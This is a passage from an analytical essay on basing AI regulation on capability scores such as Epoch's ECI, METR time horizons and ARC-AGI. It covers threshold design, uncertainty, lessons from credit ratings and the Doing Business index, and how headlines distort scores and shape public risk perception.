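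The law needs a separate clause on elicitation, the methods used to get a model's best performance. Epoch AI counts a model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings. If a model gets 60% in mathematics and 80% in programming at one setting, and 75% and 70% at another, the index uses 75% and 80%. This is reasonable, since a user can switch settings between tasks, but it means a score can only rise as people try more settings. A developer that wants to avoid the assessment therefore has no reason to try many. The law should specify the tools, the number of attempts and the spending per task, and require testing on a version of the model that doesn't refuse the questions.

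Testing after release is too late for an open-weights model, because nobody can recall the copies. Testing before release requires early access, which is feasible, since the data behind the ECI include results for pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. However, a developer may keep improving a model until release. A regulator could give a nearly finished version a provisional score and then test the released version. Companies also update models after release, and Epoch AI treats a version with a new release date as a separate model. A regulator would need a quick check to decide which updates need a full retest.

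A developer needs a way to appeal. It might argue that the tester made a mistake, that leaked questions inflated the score, or that the score is right but the model is harmless. A court can examine the first two claims with ordinary evidence, though an independent expert may have to inspect secret questions on its behalf. The third claim disputes what the score means, and the legislature has to decide whether to allow it. The legislature must also decide whether the duties apply while an appeal is pending. If they don't, a developer could escape them for most of a model's commercial life by appealing every score. Outsiders who believe a score is too low may also want to appeal.

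### Three models around a line at 153

At the end of 2025, three new models had ECI scores close to 153. The table gives their scores and intervals in two of Epoch AI's datasets:

| Model | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4) | 153.1 (151.3 to 155.1) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.9 (149.8 to 156.6) | 151.7 (150.5 to 153.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0) | 153.3 (151.7 to 155.1) |

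Based on the December scores, the law would have covered Gemini 3 Pro and exempted Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. The data don't support such a sharp distinction. If these are 90% intervals, as in Epoch AI's current method, and each estimate follows a bell curve, the chance that a model's true ability was above 153 was about 68% for Gemini 3 Pro, 48% for Gemini 3 Flash and 35% for GPT-5.2. These figures are rough because the real curves are somewhat lopsided. If the errors were independent, there was about a 27% chance that GPT-5.2 was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro.

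By September, GPT-5.2 had moved ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and over the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro remained above the threshold by only 0.06 points. Epoch AI's later pages on the two models round scores to whole points. *GPT-5.2* lists a score of 155, and *Gemini 3 Pro* lists 153, which could represent anything from 152.5 to 153.5. Whether a model meets a threshold could therefore depend on how its score is rounded.

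The interval around GPT-5.2's December score was 8 points wide. Epoch AI estimated at the time that the best score was rising by 15.5 points a year, so the interval covered about six months of progress. The 90% interval for that rate, 13 to 18 points a year, gives a range of five to seven months.

The legislature could account for the uncertainty by applying the threshold to one end of the interval instead of the estimate. In December, all three models had an upper end above 153, but none had a lower end above it. Using the lower end would give companies a reason to withhold test results, because they would benefit from a wide interval, whereas using the upper end would reward more thorough testing. But the upper end can also cover much weaker models that have few test results. In the September data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored only 143.8, but its interval reached 157.8. This mistake is acceptable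 if the duty only requires further testing, since the regulator needs more test results for such a model.

### How sure a regulator should be

How much doubt is acceptable depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that the duty would have prevented. Regulating the model has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because the money is wasted only if the model is harmless. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *pM*. Regulation is therefore the cheaper choice when

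*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose an outside assessment costs $5 million and would prevent $500 million of harm if the model is dangerous. The regulator should require it whenever *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 5/505, or about 1%.

Suppose that models become dangerous at a true ability of 155. Based on the December figures, GPT-5.2 had about an 11% chance of being above that level, so it should have had an assessment even though its score was 3 points lower. For a model with equally uncertain scores, the probability reaches 1% at a score of about 149.3, so the legal threshold should be almost 6 points below the dangerous level.

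If the law instead delays the model's release, at a cost of $2 billion, and prevents the same harm, the required probability rises to 80% and the threshold to about 157. The threshold is almost 8 points higher even though the evidence and the danger level are the same, so a legislature can't sensibly choose a threshold before it has chosen the consequence of crossing it.

These figures assume that every model above 155 is dangerous, but a general score is much weaker evidence of danger than that. If only one in ten such models is dangerous, GPT-5.2's probability falls to 1.1%, which is still barely enough to justify the assessment. No score, however high, could then justify the delay, because the probability would never exceed 10%. A regulator would need evidence about the model's specific abilities before imposing it.

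The rule's weak point is *M*, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm from a future AI-assisted attack. If *M* is a trillion dollars, practically every model should be assessed under the rule. The rule also assumes that the assessment works. If it would catch only one dangerous model in a hundred, it would prevent only a hundredth as much harm as the rule assumes. Writing down *F* and *M* doesn't settle these disputes, but it lets legislators see whether they disagree about the danger or about the cost of the paperwork.

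### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models every month. Only one model scored at least 153 in the December 2025 data, compared with 30 in September 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score when Google released it, but Epoch AI later ranked it 55th of 240 models, 20 points behind the leader. If each covered model required a $5 million assessment, developers would pay $150 million for the 30 models, much of it for models that no longer stand out.

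The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, prefers a dynamic definition based on capability that would identify the models at the current frontier. For example, a law could cover every model within 5 points of the best released one. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5, so the threshold would have been just under 157.5. Eight models scored above it, all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

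Kimi K3 missed that line by less than 0.2 points. It scored higher than any model in the data released before March 2026, and anyone can download it. A model doesn't become harmless because a rival releases a better one. Once the best score reached 173, a model with Claude Fable 5's September score would have been more than 10 points behind and exempt as well. Some dangers do shrink with time, since software makers fix the flaws that an older model could find, but nothing guarantees that they fix them as fast as the top score rises.

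The leading model also changes quickly. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders on the ECI between March 2023 and June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks, although GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023. If a law applied only to the leading model and an assessment took three months, the model would usually lose the lead before the regulator finished assessing it.

Some changes of leader are statistical accidents. In the data for that count, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. In the September refit, Claude Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. A legal duty on the developer of the leading model would have passed from OpenAI to Anthropic without either company changing anything. The public data also omits the companies' strongest unreleased models, so the regulator may not know how capable the most advanced models are.

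Drafters can avoid much of this instability by deciding a model's status once, at release, and keeping it for as long as the model is in use. They can also combine fixed and moving thresholds, using the fixed one for dangers that the legislature can describe, such as help with a known type of attack, and the moving one for abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which are most likely to appear first in the strongest models. Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), sees the same tension in the EU between rules that adapt to the market and rules that companies can predict. A moving threshold is harder for companies to predict because a developer can't know before training what score its rivals will have reached by the release date.

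### Credit ratings, university rankings and Doing Business

Governments have relied on private or unofficial scores before. In 1936, American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies to decide how much capital brokers needed. A good rating then had legal value apart from any information it gave investors. By then, the agencies were also earning most of their money from the companies whose bonds they rated.

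The arrangement failed badly in the market for mortgage securities. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 of these securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to replace the credit ratings in their rules with their own standards of creditworthiness.

Removing credit ratings from federal rules took far longer than the year Congress had allowed for the initial review. The SEC was still removing them from a rule on securities offerings in 2023. For some bonds, it replaced the rating with another numerical threshold, a modelled probability of default below 0.055%. Bank regulators instead asked banks to judge whether a borrower could meet its commitments, but still let them consult ratings. It is difficult to remove a score from the law when no better measure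 is as simple.

A company that chooses and pays its own assessor can switch to one more likely to give it the result it wants, whether that is a high rating, as it was for bond issuers, or a low score, as it would be for AI developers under the 153 rule. This matters for AI because Artificial Analysis and Arena already earn money from the companies they rank.

The UK's High Potential Individual visa, which began in May 2022, lets recent graduates of leading foreign universities work in the country without a job offer. At first, a university qualified if it was in the top 50 of at least two of three world rankings: Times Higher Education, QS and the Academic Ranking of World Universities. The first list had 37 universities, none of them in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Critics objected that the rankings are based mostly on research and reputation, which are weak evidence about an individual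 graduate. At the time, 40% of a university's QS score came from a survey of academics' opinions.

The visa rules nevertheless solve some of the drafting problems fairly well. The government publishes a separate list for each year, and the date of a graduate's degree determines which list applies, so a later change in the rankings can't take away the graduate's eligibility. A university must appear in two of three rankings, so no publisher can qualify it alone, though one publisher can still decide the result when the other two disagree. The government also kept control of the cutoff, and in November 2025 it widened the list to roughly the top 100 and capped applications at 8,000 a year. A mistake denies a graduate an opportunity or gives one to somebody less promising, so a crude measure is acceptable here.

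The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments set targets for their rank, although the index had no legal force by itself. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, used the index's data on starting a business to help decide which countries qualified for grants. Chile's rank moved between 25th and 57th within about a decade, and in 2018 Paul Romer, then the bank's chief economist, attributed much of the recent decline to changes in method.

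The bank suspended the index in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data. The law firm WilmerHale, which the bank had hired to investigate, reported a year later that staff had altered China's figures under pressure from senior managers, who disputed the finding. The changes raised China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition. The bank then ended the index, and the American aid agency had to find another measure. The index's successor, Business Ready, publishes separate scores by topic and no overall ranking.

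Rating agencies depended on fees from the issuers they rated. The World Bank, a public institution, didn't depend on fees from the countries it ranked, but it was still open to pressure because those countries were its shareholders. A government AI index would need protection from pressure by ministers as well as companies.

### Designs that demand less of the score

A rebuttable presumption, like the one in the EU's AI Act, makes false alarms less burdensome because the developer of a harmless model can get it exempted early. It also places the burden of proof on the developer, which has the best information. But the developer will naturally present the lowest capability results it can defend. A regulator should therefore require tests of the dangerous abilities under conditions it sets, and not accept a lower index score as a rebuttal. It should also be able to regulate a specialised model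 despite a low general score.

A lighter design uses the score only to decide which models get further tests. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*, such a filter is mainly meant to give regulators insight into large-scale risks and to make companies invest enough in understanding them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also says that a threshold should trigger further scrutiny, and calls for a mechanism to update it. It adds that courts could use training compute as a sign that a developer should have foreseen some harm. A high capability score could serve the same purpose in a lawsuit, even if no statute mentioned it.

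Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and disclose the results. An index could help define "most capable" in such a law. If the index misclassified a model, the developer would run one unnecessary round of tests or miss a round that a regulator could still order. This design works only if someone has the power to act on the results.

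Legislators can also combine several measures. Suppose a law uses a general index, a cybersecurity index and training compute. Each measure flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent:

| The law covers a model if it crosses | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| any of the three lines | 99% | 49% |
| at least two | 90% | 10% |
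| all three | 51% | 1% |

An "any" rule suits a light duty, such as a report or a further test, while an "all" rule suits a more burdensome one. The "all" rule has a serious flaw when companies want to avoid the law, because a developer can escape by getting below just one threshold instead of all three. The two-out-of-three rule would miss a specialised hacking model that crossed only the cybersecurity threshold, although the rule looks attractive in the table. In practice, the errors also aren't independent. A model that does unexpectedly well on one index will often do well on the others, which brings the three rows of the table closer together.

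All these designs would work better if a public body maintained the index, as governments already do with consumer price indices. American law ties Social Security pensions and income tax brackets to figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau normally treats its main published figures as final but keeps improving its methods for future ones. When it discovered an error in its 1999 data, Congress passed a law to compensate pensioners, whose benefits had risen by 2.4% instead of 2.5%.

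AI models change faster than shopping baskets, so the body would need enough staff to keep up. The data behind the ECI include nearly 60 models released between January and mid-August 2026, or almost two a week. But most of them were well behind the leaders, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that only five to ten American companies produce frontier systems. A public laboratory could run quick tests on every model and reserve the expensive tests for those near a threshold.

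CAISI and UK AISI already have much of the expertise needed to run an official index. CAISI's practice of choosing benchmarks before seeing the results would make such an index harder to manipulate. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, and a minister could be tempted to ask for a method that favours domestic companies. The legislature could give the head of the index a fixed term, require notice before any change in method, and require the body to publish scores under both the old and new methods for a year. Developers and outsiders could then see which models a change had moved across the threshold, and by how much.

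## How scores reach the public and what they do to perceived risk

A score could affect how worried people are about AI even if it has no legal force. It usually first appears in a technical post that explains the conditions of the test. News reports drop some of those conditions, and many readers see only a number in a headline. Anyone can check these steps by comparing the texts, but it is much harder to establish whether the number then changes what readers believe about danger. People who write about AI mostly assume that it does.

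### How METR computes the time horizon

Few AI measurements have spread as widely as METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the metric "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Their 170 tasks ranged from choosing which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds, to software projects of around 30 hours. In between were fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and writing a script to convert data from one format to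 another (56 minutes). For most tasks, the human time is an average over the skilled people who completed them. METR then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. The ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, whereas METR bases difficulty on the time people take, so its result is in hours.

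In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers and put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November. They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

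Half is a low success rate for most work. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter. If that ratio still holds and the curve has the right shape, a 27-hour horizon implies:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 95% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last two rows are calculated, not measured. One of the paper's main authors estimates, in a note on the method's limits, that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths (METR, 2026). Still, the table shows how much a headline can change when a different success rate is used.

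A model's success rate on individual tasks near its 50% time horizon can be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From the chart to the headline

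*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) covered the November update, but its headline gives no success rate. Twenty-seven hours is also about three and a half working days, not a week. The headline does add that AI "still fails the judgment test", a limitation many reports leave out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

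Both articles report that the original chart showed task length doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper gave a doubling time of seven months. Over a year, doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by 8, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by 3.3. The four-month figure fits the later data better, since horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, according to METR's note, or one doubling every three and a half months. But readers who think the doubling time was always four months will miss that growth sped up.

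Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told readers on 25 February that AI was getting "twice as good" every seven months. A model that can do tasks twice as long is not twice as good in any general sense, and METR warns in a note that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work people can hand over. Coast FM also said the latest result had turned the mood from "feverish to panicked". On 3 March METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements. The correction probably explains why Joel Becker of METR recalled a horizon of 14 and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while Lee gave METR's figure as 12. Both numbers were well inside the very wide margin of error.

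The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, though some readers also take it to be the time an AI can work alone. Models usually finish the same task several times faster. The horizon also doesn't apply to every kind of work. In its note, METR puts horizons for using a computer by sight 40 to 100 times lower than for software, and estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee is about two minutes.

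The length of a task also depends on who is timed. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer nine hours might therefore take an experienced colleague half an hour to two hours. METR's tasks come with little background, so its time estimates mostly reflect how long a newcomer would take.

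The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test the possibility that METR used stronger programmers for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well. In its January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

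Even the equal steps on the chart may mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

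### ARC-AGI and the return to zero

The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that are new to the model and that people can solve without special knowledge. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first test in December 2024. The version released the following spring scored about 3% on the second test, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the ARC Prize competition had reached 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2026, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

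ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software around the model that controls what it can remember between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets each model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

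| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Both columns are correct. The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on it by almost 11 points. The adapter score is closer to what a determined user could get from the model, so it matters more to someone worried about misuse.

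OpenAI's announcement highlighted Astra's 99.9%, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026. Many reports compared that score, which came from an adapted harness, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. Constantin (2026) acknowledges in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that The Next Web's own launch coverage did the same. On the standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already shown how much the setup affected GPT-5.6 Sol's results. If its 7.8% also tripled, the adapted comparison would be 99.9% against roughly 23%. Astra was far ahead by either method, but the widely reported comparison exaggerated the jump.

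The test's name adds to the confusion. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, so a reader may well take "100% on ARC-AGI" to mean that AGI has arrived. ARC Prize said it was not claiming this. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but not, despite the test's name, proof of AGI. The achievement was still real, since Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels. Another result supports Marcus's caution. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, more than ten times o3's score in 2025, but nobody would call it more generally intelligent than o3.

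### Tests made of what models can't do

ARC Prize wants its tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so it looks for tasks that people can do and models can't. This is a sensible way to guide research, but it makes models' first scores on a new test nearly meaningless as a measure of overall ability.

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks that people can do, and the best AI model solves 900 of them. A test maker builds a benchmark from the 100 it fails, so the model scores 0%. A year later, a new model solves the same 900 tasks and 50 of the 100 in the benchmark, so it scores 50%. The share of all tasks solved has risen from 90% to 95%, but headlines based on the benchmark would report first that AI can't do what any person can, and then that it has gone from nothing to halfway in a year.

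Other test makers also choose tasks that current models fail, some of them openly. Kwa and colleagues point out that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam filtered out questions that the best models of the day could answer. METR says in its note that it mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two. When Artificial Analysis replaced tests in its index in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to about 50, although no model had got worse. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, on inventing new ideas, and the leading models will probably start near the bottom again. People will learn very little from a low score about how dangerous those models are, since helping with hacking may be among the tasks that models can already do and the test leaves out.

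### The market reaction to DeepSeek

On Monday 27 January 2025, the chip maker Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion. A week earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weights reasoning model. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%, a difference of less than a fifth of a question.

R1's benchmark scores had been public for four trading days before the stock market crash, so the scores alone don't easily explain it. In those days, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and commentators cited R1's results alongside a training cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek had already published that figure in December for V3, the model it used to build R1. The figure covered only the chip time for the final training run, not the earlier research and failed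 experiments.

Investors seem to have concluded that good models would need far fewer chips. The scores were probably necessary for the fall in Nvidia's shares, because R1's low cost would not have mattered to investors without its near tie with o1. But the scores were not enough by themselves. Nvidia's shares regained over two-fifths of the loss the next day, although the scores had not changed, which suggests that many investors had come to doubt their conclusion about chips.

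Investors also feared for profits. The crash shows that capability news can quickly change beliefs on which investors have staked a lot of money, but it doesn't show that anyone became more afraid of AI itself. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry, which is a worry about losing a race. National comparisons based on Arena scores add to that worry, and someone who mainly fears falling behind may want fewer safety rules.

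### An AGI score for a wide audience

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many others, rates AI systems with a single percentage that is easy to understand at a glance. The score covers ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, such as reasoning, mathematics, visual processing and memory, and each ability counts for 10%. A score of 100% would mean that an AI matches a well-educated adult in all ten. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

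Readers can easily mistake a percentage like this for a measure of how soon AGI will arrive. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. This projection holds only if the remaining 43 points are as easy to gain as the last 30. But GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and like GPT-4 it scored zero on storing long-term memories. Further gains have to come from the abilities that have improved least, and may be slower unless someone finds a method that fixes one of them all at once. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total can mislead, since a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

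The score lists its ten parts, which makes the weak spots easy to see. But like any average, it is a weak signal of risk, because a large improvement in hacking ability might not change it at all.

### What the polls can and can't show

Americans are worried about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, 64% of US adults said that AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

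The questions measure different things. Someone can think AI is developing too fast because of jobs, electricity bills or schoolwork without ever having thought about extinction. The 73% includes people who are only "somewhat" concerned. A question that mentions human survival also prompts respondents to think about it. Agreement among five differently worded surveys is therefore better evidence of a negative mood than any one percentage.

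None of these questions is about a score. In the weeks before the AP-NORC results, GPT-6 Astra launched with its 99.9% score, but the White House Accord was also signed and company leaders publicly called for a slowdown. Even with polls taken before and after a famous result, its effect would be hard to detect. If a headline raises concern by 10 points among the tenth of adults who notice it, the national figure rises by only 1 point. With 1,000 people in each poll, a change smaller than about 4 points could plausibly be due to chance. Detecting a 1-point change would take around 18,000 people in each poll, and other events that week could still have caused it.

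Comparisons between countries also suggest that scores aren't the main influence. People everywhere can read the same leaderboards, yet Ipsos's 32-country *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Local experience, politics and the news must account for much of that difference.

An experiment could separate these causes by showing randomly chosen people different information. The closest well-known example is Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. So headlines can change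 stated concern, at least for the length of a survey. But the catastrophic headlines described dangers outright, while a benchmark headline leaves readers to draw their own conclusion, which may be that AI will be useful.

No published experiment seems to vary a capability score and measure fear. Kwa and colleagues mention earlier research that asked professional forecasters whether AI would be among the public's top concerns by 2030, given various benchmark results, but this shows only how forecasters think scores and public concern are linked. Researchers could test the link directly and cheaply by telling one group that a model completes 27-hour tasks half the time, telling a second that AI can do a week's work, telling a third nothing, and asking all three the same questions a month later.

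### Dread, familiarity and anchors

Older research on risk gives some reasons to expect an effect. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic found that laypeople's fears depend on much more than expected deaths. They see more risk in a technology that inspires dread, meaning it seems uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. They also tend to see more risk in one that is new and poorly understood. American students and members of a women's civic group ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

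AI fits the description of a dreaded and unfamiliar risk fairly well, though using a chatbot every day probably makes it feel more familiar. A rising score could add to dread if people take it as a sign that AI is slipping out of control, but it could as easily bore them. Slovic argued that an accident's effect on the public depends on what it seems to signal about the future, and the same may be true of a test result.

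People's estimates can also shift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Scores such as "57% of AGI" or "99.9%" might well shift people's estimates of the danger in the same way, especially since most people have no other number to go on. This is a guess based on general psychology, though, not a finding about AI scores.

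### Alarm without cause and false reassurance

The argument that scores frighten people needlessly rests on how badly models still do at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts of task length with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, METR-style horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

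Part of that gap may come from the unit of measurement. If people who know the code work 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors, a horizon measured in contractor hours will be 5 to 18 times as long as one measured in staff hours. This would still leave a gap of roughly 2 to 7 times for OpenAI, which is large enough to make a forecast unreliable. Naam objects more to the extrapolation than to METR's measurements.

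People who dismiss a score because the model failed at office work are also making a mistake. A model too unreliable to employ can still be dangerous, because a criminal can try a hundred times and use the one attempt that works.

Low scores on new tests can also falsely reassure people. Someone who read in March 2026 that the best models scored under 1% on puzzles any person can solve might have expected to be safe for years, but GPT-6 Astra arrived less than six months later. Gaps in the data can falsely reassure people too. METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. In spring 2026 it had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 and considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the chart was least informative about the most capable models.

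Experts have misjudged AI progress in both directions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours in February, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but the January forecast was nearly right. The February result was a noisy measurement of a steep trend, and even a specialist who knew how noisy it was took it as a sign that the trend had shifted.
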